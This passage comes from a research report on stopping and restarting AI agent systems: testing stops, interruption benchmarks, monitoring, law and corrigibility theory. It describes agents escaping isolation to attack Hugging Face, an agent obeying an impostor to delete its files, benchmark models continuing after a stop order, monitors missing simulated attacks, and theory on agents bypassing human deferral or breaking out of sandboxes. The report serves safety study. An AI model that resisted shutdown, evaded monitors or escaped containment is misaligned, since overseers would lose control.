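The instant halt is the fastest and takes the fewest actions, but it strands 500 customers. The planned wind-down creates 500 new schedules and sends 600 emails, and all 1,100 of these actions are intended. The lost message allows 101 more cancellations, and the agent creating new schedules runs out of time with one customer left. Testers should therefore count planned wind-down actions separately from actions that should not have happened.

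In an emergency, the longest stopping time matters more than the average, which can hide the worst runs. If 99 stops take 2 seconds each and one takes 40 minutes, the average is about 26 seconds.

A quick decision to stop doesn't guarantee few late actions. In one set of results in *Airlock*, the system took about 0.4 seconds at each of three sizes to decide what to contain. There were 9 contaminated actions after the alert at the smallest size, 59 at the middle size and 11 at the largest.

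### How often to test

A stop that once worked can break without anyone noticing. Process plants have the same problem with shutdown valves, which may sit unused for years, so their engineers run proof tests to find hidden failures. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the process-plant standard IEC 61511 bases the frequency of these tests on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection won't work when needed.

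Let *λ* be the rate of failures that nobody notices and *τ* the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the protection has failed is close to zero. It rises to about *λτ* just before the next test, so the average is about *λτ* ÷ 2. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, also describes this figure as the average share of time the protection is out of action.

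If a stop fails unnoticed an average of 0.1 times a year and is tested yearly, each fault lasts about half a year before a test finds it. The chance that the stop is broken when needed is therefore about 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5 per cent. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent.

The monthly figure assumes that each test can find every kind of failure. Suppose monthly tests on a copy can find only 80 per cent of failures, and the rest appear only in a full yearly test. The average is then 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.3 per cent. Three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from failures the monthly test can't find, so testing the copy every week would help little.

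*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits the simple formula to protections needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. It also assumes quick repairs. A company that stops its agents every week falls outside these limits, but each stop can serve as a test if somebody checks the result.

The harder problem for agents is estimating *λ*. A valve wears out gradually, but an agent system may lose its stop when someone installs an update or adds a tool that bypasses the harness. The company should test after every such change as well as on a schedule. Guidelines from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describe how plants update their failure rates and test intervals from operating experience, and companies running agents could do the same.

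Risknowlogy points out that a full test often means interrupting the plant and losing money. Stopping the live billing migration could also strand real customers. But if the company uses one switch per customer, it can safely stop the payment work at any moment, which makes a live test much easier to justify.

### What a clean record proves

Even a long run of successful tests leaves some doubt about whether a stop will work. If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence.

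| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matches the 12 trials of the Siemens humanoid robot, and the third matches the interceptor that stopped an agent in all 120 runs. In a group of 200 agents, a failure rate of 2.5 per cent would leave five running on average.

These limits apply only to the conditions in the tests. A thousand successful stops between tool calls provide no evidence about stops during a call. The tests also have to be independent, so repeating a case doesn't count as trying a new one. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each system by reusing 24 basic cases, and warns against treating the trials as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

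### Testing whether agents obey an interruption

In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* reported a lack of standard tests for how agents respond to human interruption during long tasks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from the same line of research, followed in June with 1,072 scenarios covering 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including 67 that test for failure to respond to an interruption.

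Human experts wrote seven complete interruption scenarios. GPT-5.4 used them to produce 100 more, and automated checks and scoring reduced these to 60. In a typical scenario, an agent is running a warehouse, a laboratory or a medication dispenser when someone tells it to stop. Another model then plays a user who urges the agent to continue because the job is nearly finished or a deadline is close. The exchange lasts up to four turns, and all the tools are simulated.

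A judging model reads the whole exchange. It marks the agent unsafe if the agent carries out queued work, publishes results or resumes without permission, even if it acknowledged the order to stop. A safe agent may check the system's status, pause, cancel queued work, save its progress and ask for permission to resume.

Jia and colleagues tested 12 models, running each scenario once with a prompt that told the agent it was trusted to work independently and once with a prompt that warned it about safety. Agents acted unsafely in 12.3 per cent of interruption tests, as judged by Llama 4 Maverick, one of the judging models. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 91 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 never did. Without Llama 3.3, the average would be about 5 per cent.

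The choice of judge can greatly change such results. In a related set of tests, where someone corrected the agent instead of stopping it, Maverick labelled the agent's behaviour unsafe 84.7 per cent of the time. By the verdicts of GPT-5.4, the main judge, this was one of the less common problems. In a sample covering all 16 kinds of behaviour, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched individual human verdicts 78 per cent of the time, while pairs of human reviewers agreed 80 per cent of the time.

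A short test may also miss agents that act unsafely only in later turns. Jia and colleagues examined four unsafe interruption cases closely, and in all four the agent first did something unsafe after its second turn. In a separate set of 180 scenarios covering all 16 kinds of behaviour, allowing ten turns instead of four raised the unsafe rate from 43 to 49 per cent.

These rules are useful for testing obedience, but they could reward a bad stop in the billing migration. An agent would pass if it paused at once and left 500 customers without a schedule, but fail if it finished those schedules after the order to stop, unless the scenario explicitly allowed a wind-down.

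Xu's tests come closer to covering both questions because they include pauses and hard stops and check what happened in the outside system. But they replay recorded model replies on a single computer, so they can't show whether a live agent would obey or how several agents would affect each other. A fuller test would send a stop order to a group of live agents, interfere with some of the messages and then check every customer's schedule. Agents that recognise a test may behave better than they do in ordinary work, so the company should take the same measurements whenever it stops them during real work.

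## Who may stop the system, and when it may start again

Someone has to decide when to stop the agents, however well the company has tested the stop. That person can stop them too late, or stop them when nothing is wrong. Making the stop easier to use reduces late stops but tends to increase unnecessary ones.

### Stopping too late and stopping without cause

Anyone may press the emergency button on an escalator, and people need no training to see that somebody is caught in the steps. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

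The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody pressed one within about two minutes.

Publicizing stop buttons is risky because a sudden stop can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Passengers do misuse train alarms. One British operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

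Trained people with clear authority also fail to stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

A needless stop can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government then issued a similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

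### Matching the stop to the person

The less harm a stop does, the more people can safely have access to it. Let *p* be the chance that something is wrong, *H* the harm a stop would prevent, and *C* the harm the stop would do. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*.

Suppose an employee suspects that the copying agent in the original billing migration is garbling addresses. If each bad record costs $2.50 to correct, letting the agent copy its last 4,000 customers would cost $10,000. An instant halt and a planned wind-down would both stop the copying agent immediately. But the instant halt would also strand 500 customers, about 50 of whom would miss a payment if the repair took three days. At $20 per missed payment, that would cost $1,000. The wind-down might cost $50 in lost time.

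| Stop | Cost of the stop | Worth using if the chance of a real fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| Planned wind-down | $50 | 0.5% |
| Instant halt | $1,000 | 10% |

An employee who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a fault should therefore start the wind-down but not the instant halt. If the company uses a separate switch for each customer, an instant halt strands nobody, so the company can give everyone the instant-halt button too.

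The comparison assumes that both stops prevent the same harm, which wouldn't be true of a data leak.

California's refinery rules divide the authority similarly. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The operator might not answer, so the billing company could let the software act on an employee's request for an instant halt after two minutes without a reply.

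| Command | Who may give it |
|---|---|
| Planned wind-down | any employee, or the monitoring software |
| Instant halt | the operator on duty, or any employee if the operator doesn't reply in two minutes |
| Restart | a named manager, with a second person who has checked the system |

The manager responsible for finishing the migration on time shouldn't be the only person able to stop it, because that manager has a reason to wait. Employees also need to know that an honest false alarm won't get them into trouble.

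A login requirement can keep people from stopping an agent that controls physical equipment. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. For such equipment, Perez proposes a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

### Orders from the wrong person

An agent can also stop too readily. Perez cites a case documented by Shapira and colleagues in which a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had judged who was speaking mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

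Shutting down was probably the least harmful of the three actions. Someone can restart an agent but may not be able to recover deleted files, and the stranger could use the privileges to do more damage. The authority to stop an agent should therefore not include the authority to delete its work or transfer its access. Under that rule, an impostor with an employee's stolen login could cause a needless wind-down, which costs $50 in the example.

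The harness can check the signature on a stop order, but a signature proves only who sent the order, so the harness also needs a list of who may stop which jobs. Each order should name the job it applies to. Otherwise, someone could save a genuine order from last week's migration and use it to stop this week's.

Stopping the system can require lighter checks than restarting it. If the login system fails during an emergency, the harness might accept a wind-down order from anyone inside the company's network, and staff could identify the sender afterwards. It should never accept a restart order without first verifying who sent it.

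### How long an alarm takes to become a halt

The 10-second leases described earlier limit how long agents can keep starting actions after an operator orders a stop. But a longer delay comes before that order, because the monitoring software has to detect the problem and alert somebody, who then has to work out what the alert means.

OpenAI changed its procedure for this after an incident in July 2026. During an internal security test, about 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

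Under the new procedure, described by Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Under the rule, a responder who still doesn't know what is happening after half an hour must pause the agents. Under many other procedures, that responder would keep investigating. The rule still depends on somebody answering the alert. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which wouldn't require anyone to answer.

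Thirty minutes is too long for some jobs. Suppose the creating agent in the billing migration starts entering wrong amounts at customer 5,001, and the monitor detects the error immediately.

| Time from alarm to halt | Wrong schedules at 10 a second | Wrong schedules at one every six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 5,000 (all that remain) | 300 |

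At the faster speed, the agent finishes the job in 8 minutes 20 seconds, long before the responders have to decide. Slowing the agents down would limit the damage, but it would lengthen a migration from about 17 minutes at 10 customers a second to nearly 17 hours at one customer every six seconds.

Alternatively, the software could start the prepared wind-down as soon as the alarm sounds, then give the responders 30 minutes to decide whether to restart. Whether this is sensible depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose the company runs 1,000 jobs a day, one of which has a serious fault. If the monitor catches that fault but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other jobs, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one, so each alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. With the costs in the earlier example, that chance is easily high enough to justify an automatic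 wind-down but slightly too low to justify an instant halt.

A monitor can also miss the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, running each through the monitor ten times. Axios reports that half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs and only eight were caught every time.

Even a monitor that predicts violations may not give people enough time to act. Perez cites a system by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every 20 seconds, people have more than a minute's warning. At 10 steps a second, they have less than half a second, so only software could respond in time.

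### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. A system running a billing migration would probably not count as high-risk. The supplier of a high-risk system must build in a way for a human overseer to halt it "in a safe state". The company using the system must assign the overseer, and must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

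The Act doesn't define "safe state" or specify who may order a halt and on what evidence. It also doesn't specify the order in which a system's parts should stop, which records to keep, or who may approve a restart. Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

These gaps are worse when several companies are involved. The Act requires a company that suspends a system to notify the supplier and the authorities, but it doesn't require the companies to coordinate the stop. If the billing company wants the old system's vendor to halt its helper agent within a minute, it needs to put that in their contract. Relying on goodwill is risky. Security companies and internet registries cooperated voluntarily to contain the 2008 Conficker computer worm, and one participant said the group couldn't force anyone to do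 anything because members would quit.

The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main group of high-risk systems now has until 2 December 2027, and that the human-oversight duties haven't changed. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time. It could use that time to define a safe state, but the extension doesn't require it to.

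### Few laws require a stop

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements. Only seven contain any binding stop requirement. Three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by letting a regulator order a company to suspend the service.

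Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, since no single agency is in charge.

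None of the 40 documents specifies the order in which a system should stop or who may approve its return to service. However, the survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now use AI, and these could also be used to stop a system. California, for example, suspended Cruise's permits under its vehicle rules.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying or withholding a model, but according to Perez, none provides for halting one that is already running.

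There is also little public information about the stop features in AI products. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, reviewed 30 deployed agents. According to Perez's summary, most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. The products may have better controls than their developers disclose, but a company choosing between them can't tell without asking the developers or running its own tests.

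### Bills in the United States

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

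Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system offered to others would be covered only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A draft of the bill would have the department annually update its definitions of the companies and technology covered. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and could face penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

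The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, even though Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack. The department would act only after an incident, and if a company took the full 15 days to report it, most agent jobs would be over before an order arrived.

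Perez notes that the bill would require companies to preserve the model and its operating records when a stop is ordered. The department would also have to consider requiring a way to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. A company could ask for an order to be reconsidered within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for starting again.

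An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, also addressed the harm a shutdown can do. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider before a shutdown whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to think about who depended on a model, but not about what work it would leave unfinished.

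*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills that members of Congress introduced in September 2026, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could be a better place for detailed rules on winding down and restarting than a law about emergency orders.

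### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez studied reports of harm in the AI Incident Database, excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez didn't count a later investigation or lawsuit as a stop.

Of the 241 stops, 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made the other 209. In 340 of the cases without a stop, there was a way to stop the system but nobody used it, as with the escalator at Davis station. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had built the technology for it or had the legal authority to require it.

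Legal authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases. For agents, meaning systems that acted on their own over several steps, 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology instead. But people stopped agents in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for other systems.

The study has several weaknesses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident separately, and Perez settled differences using rules fixed in advance. Their classifications of what had stopped the system matched in about 80 per cent of cases, but those of whether a stop would have been feasible matched in only about 60 per cent. Perez also chose to count deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps, which considerably raised the share of legal gaps.

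The database also records only reported harm, so it is less likely to include cases where somebody stopped a system before it did any damage. The true share of stops is therefore probably higher than 20 per cent. For the same reason, the study can't show how often people stop a system without cause. It also provides little evidence about groups of software agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents of any kind, and among the 30 that lacked the technology to stop the system, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents.

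### Resetting without restarting

Resetting a machine's emergency stop must not start the machine, and large electric motors have a similar protection against restarting after a power cut. If the power fails, a circuit breaker opens, and the motor stays off until somebody resets the breaker, even if the power has returned. Otherwise, a saw could start while someone was clearing its blade.

Lifting a stop should only allow someone to begin the restart procedure. Agent software such as OpenClaw can instead resume stopped agents automatically. Perez recommends that emergency government orders expire after a short period unless the government renews them. That would protect companies from endless shutdowns, but when an order expires, someone should still have to follow the restart procedure.

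### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation has a well-developed procedure for returning a stopped system to service. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China and later than the other main regulators. The emergency order took effect immediately but included a short wind-down, since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Aircraft already flying could continue to their "soonest planned landing".

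The problem was how flight-control software interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so replacing a broken part wouldn't have fixed it. Boeing changed the software, regulators reviewed it, and pilots received new training. The agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began, and listed the corrective actions each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

Perez points out that the original order made the fleet's return depend on whether the risk had gone, not on a set date or the end of the accident investigation. This is a good rule for agents too. Scheduling a restart for Monday morning puts pressure on everyone to declare the problem solved by then, while waiting for a complete explanation could take months.

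The two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026 came back in a similar way. The government had pointed to a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and access then returned in stages, though no law required either step.

### Restarting the billing migration

Suppose an operator stops the original billing migration on a Friday, and the recovery program creates the 500 missing schedules. That leaves 5,500 customers on new schedules and 4,500 on old ones. On Monday the company wants to resume the migration.

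The agents' old list still contains 4,500 customers, but it is out of date. Over the weekend, 12 of them closed their accounts and staff moved another three by hand. If the agents simply resumed, they could set up payments for 12 people who had left and give three others a second schedule. The restart therefore needs a procedure of its own:

1. Confirm that someone has fixed the cause of the stop. A second person should check the fix.
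2. Leave the old permissions expired. The agents worked under fencing number 7 and the recovery program under number 8, so the restarted group gets number 9, and both billing systems refuse anything lower. Approvals from Friday don't carry over, because the people who gave them didn't know about the stop.
3. Compare the records with both billing systems. If the outcome of a call is still unknown, leave that customer out until someone has settled it.
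4. Make a new plan from the results. Here it covers 4,485 customers, plus the 700 who have moved but haven't received an email.
5. Check that the new plan can be stopped safely. The saved details for restoring old schedules may have changed over the weekend too.
6. Start the agents in an order that avoids new gaps. The creating agent should be working before the cancelling agent removes any more schedules.
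7. Move 50 customers, pause, and check the results before continuing with the rest.

Each agent should start in a new conversation containing the verified facts and the new plan, because interrupted agents often keep working from old assumptions. The company should also reread its own material, since an email telling customers that the move is on Friday will be wrong for everyone who moves on Monday.

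Restarting after a short pause takes fewer steps. If responders find after ten minutes that the alarm was false, the company can limit its comparison to the records that changed during the pause. It still has to issue new permissions, because the 10-second leases will have expired.

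## What proposals for corrigible AI assume about stopping

A restart procedure matters only if the agents accepted the stop. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on corrigible AI, meaning systems that accept correction and shutdown. Most of their formal models treat the stop as a single moment when the agent's activity ends, and they barely cover half-finished work.

### The conditions for corrigibility

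Nate Soares and colleagues set out the original conditions in 2015. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote them in full. In brief, a corrigible system should:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they have broken
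4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or changes itself

All four conditions are about how the system deals with the people in charge of it. The agents in the billing migration could meet all four and still strand 500 customers. The word "assist" could be read to cover some of this problem, since an agent that helped with its own shutdown might report which customers were stranded.

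In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduces the aim to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In Thornley's model, the press leads to immediate shutdown, and nothing happens after the shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) likewise treats shutdown as a state the agent can't leave.

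These simplifications make it easier to study whether an agent will resist shutdown. They suit the game-playing program MuZero, Thornley's example of an agent people can easily shut down, because abandoning a game of chess harms nobody, but they fit the billing migration badly.

### Making an agent indifferent to the stop

Utility indifference is the oldest of the main proposals. An agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. An agent that expects more utility from finishing a job than from being stopped has a reason to avoid the stop. Under utility indifference, the designer adds just enough utility when a stop order comes that the agent expects the same amount whether or not it is stopped. After the order, the agent pursues a second goal, shutting down.

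The compensation removes the agent's reason to resist being stopped, but it also removes its reason to prepare for a stop. For example, saving the details of the old payment schedules before cancelling them slows the job slightly and helps only if someone stops the job partway, so the compensated agent has no reason to do it.

| | Details saved | Details not saved |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody stops the job | 9.5 | 10 |
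| Utility if stopped, before compensation | 4 | 1 |
| Compensation | 5.5 | 9 |
| Utility if stopped, after compensation | 9.5 | 10 |

The compensation covers a shortfall of any size, so the agent does better by not saving the details. Carey and Everitt note more generally that such an agent need not have any incentive to preserve equipment used only during a shutdown, and the saved details fit that description.

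A later version, causal indifference, avoids the problem. The agent evaluates its plan as if somebody outside its influence had fixed the order in advance, once as "stop" and once as "continue". If it gives the two cases equal weight, the plan with saved details is worth 6.75 and the plan without them 5.5, so it saves them. According to Carey and Everitt, the agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, so they may give the wrong order.

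Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 paper "Safely Interruptible Agents" addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. For example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, but people carry it indoors whenever it rains. The robot may learn to avoid outdoor work because the interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps the interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, so it eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it.

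In this approach, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen actions with others. The designer could have the agent shut down or wind down its work, for example by creating the 500 missing schedules and then waiting. The drawback is similar to that of utility indifference. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to keep the number of half-moved customers small.

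### The off-switch game when stopping is costly

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives an agent an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The agent's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Being switched off is therefore evidence that its plan was bad. The agent can act at once or defer, by proposing the plan and letting the human decide whether to switch the agent off.

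Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human can tell good plans from bad ones and a stopped plan is worth 0, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops every bad plan.

Stopping a job partway usually does cost something. Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good, *G* the gain from a good plan, *L* the loss from a bad one and *c* the cost of stopping. A human who knows all of these will stop a bad plan only if *c* is less than *L*, so:

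- acting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- deferring is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*) × min(*c*, *L*)

If stopping causes a loss of 5, deferring is worth 4. If the loss is 10 or more, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, because the human gains nothing by stopping even a bad plan.

The agent has a reason not to defer if the human doesn't know how much value stopping loses. Suppose stopping loses 12 units of value and the human stops every bad plan anyway. Deferring is then worth 6 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, which is 0.8 less than acting without asking. The agent bypasses the human because it has information about the unfinished work that the human lacks, not because it is pursuing a goal of its own.

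If the human makes mistakes, a smaller loss from stopping is enough to matter. The last column of the table assumes a human who doesn't consider this loss and misjudges one in five good plans and one in five bad ones.

| Cost of stopping | Human knows the cost | Human stops every bad plan | Human misjudges one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |
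| 12 | 2 | 1.2 | −1.3 |

Since acting is worth 2, a cost of about 4.5 is enough to make deferring to the error-prone human a losing choice.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a version in which the agent learns the human's preferences from examples. They prove that when the human makes mistakes, the agent accepts supervision only if it tracks its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases, an agent that relied on a single best guess never deferred.

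The calculation suggests that reducing the harm done by stopping a job also gives an agent of this kind a stronger reason to accept the stop. Moving each customer with a single switch, as in the redesigned migration, brings that harm close to zero.

When stopping would cause a lot of disruption, the human needs to know how much. The agent's own estimate is poor evidence, because an agent that tends to resist being stopped could exaggerate. The harness's shared count of customers without a schedule would be better evidence.

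### Indifference to when the end comes

Thornley's theorems show why these incentives are hard to remove. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually have a preference about the button too.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent's preferences can change once someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares what people want could similarly prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also a sign that something may be badly wrong. This second reason seems less persuasive when the stop is ordered to save money, because such an order is weaker evidence that continuing would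 do harm.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes changing the preferences themselves. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the sequence of situations and actions up to the agent's shutdown. It might prefer a 100-step trajectory that moves 60 customers to a 100-step trajectory that moves 50, but it would have no preference between either of them and any 200-step trajectory, however good. Here, preferring an option means always choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random.

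This and some other conditions imply that the agent acts as if it could not affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give up anything to delay shutdown or bring it forward.

In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen and colleagues trained small language models in this way, reducing the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. They then gave the models 500 new problems in which a model could influence when it was shut down by accepting a lower score for any given length.

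| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

Influencing shutdown was the models' most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on almost none afterwards. The problems were multiple-choice questions about collecting points, so this is an early test of the method under conditions very different from a live job. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown where doing so was harmless or better.

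Thorstad argues that this neutrality has a serious drawback, because longer trajectories are often better. In a simple grid game, an agent can press a button to get three more moves and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time and would do the same even if the extra moves led to a thousand coins.

The same property affects a wind-down. A neutral agent wouldn't resist being stopped before it had created the 500 missing schedules, but it also wouldn't ask for the 50 seconds it needs to create them, because asking would be an attempt to lengthen its trajectory. The harness would have to grant the time without being asked. Within that fixed time, the agent could still be led to do the repair well by its preferences between trajectories of equal length, if they cover what it leaves behind.

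### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach keeps the agent's incentive to finish but gives obedience more weight. A fixed bonus for obeying can fail when enough work remains. If obeying a stop is worth 1,000 points and each customer moved is worth one, an agent with 4,000 customers left scores higher by ignoring the order. With an infinite bonus, moving one customer or 4,000 makes no difference to the total, so the agent can no longer compare ways of doing the job.

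Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank the goals. The agent first compares its options by how well they comply with the human's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to choose between options that comply equally well. An agent under a stop order could still choose the way of stopping that leaves the task in the best condition. But somebody would have to decide whether spending 50 seconds creating schedules counts as stopping.

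Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five ranked objectives:

1. wait for a human's approval before acting
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions with large or irreversible effects
5. do the task

Each objective has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10, and the weights, in order, are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 86 points. Truthfulness, low impact and the task together can add at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so the agent would still end up with a lower total by skipping approval.

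In this model, an agent that has been switched off stays off while the world continues to change. This is more realistic than assuming that nothing happens after a stop, and it means the model can include customers missing payments. But Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes that switching the agent off immediately does no harm on average, which the designer has to ensure. Nayebi also proves that a fully corrigible agent can still leave people worse off.

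The fourth objective could also discourage repairs. It compares an action's effects with those of doing nothing for one step. Doing nothing is harmful when 500 customers have no schedule, but a badly chosen measure of impact might still penalise the agent for proposing to help them.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI system shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. The system would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability could break out, reach a shutdown button and switch itself off. A system without such abilities couldn't get out, so its best remaining option would be to do the work.

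Conitzer wants the system to shut down "gracefully and quickly". These goals can conflict when the system is partway through a job, as they do in the billing migration.

Conitzer worries more about delay. A system trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes to the world in the process. It might also use the time to make sure its shutdown couldn't fail.

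Another danger is that people might rely on such a system for years before it finds a way out and switches itself off. Conitzer suggests exits that a system can find either immediately or never. It would help to let an agent try the exits before it starts a job, while no customer's schedule depends on it.

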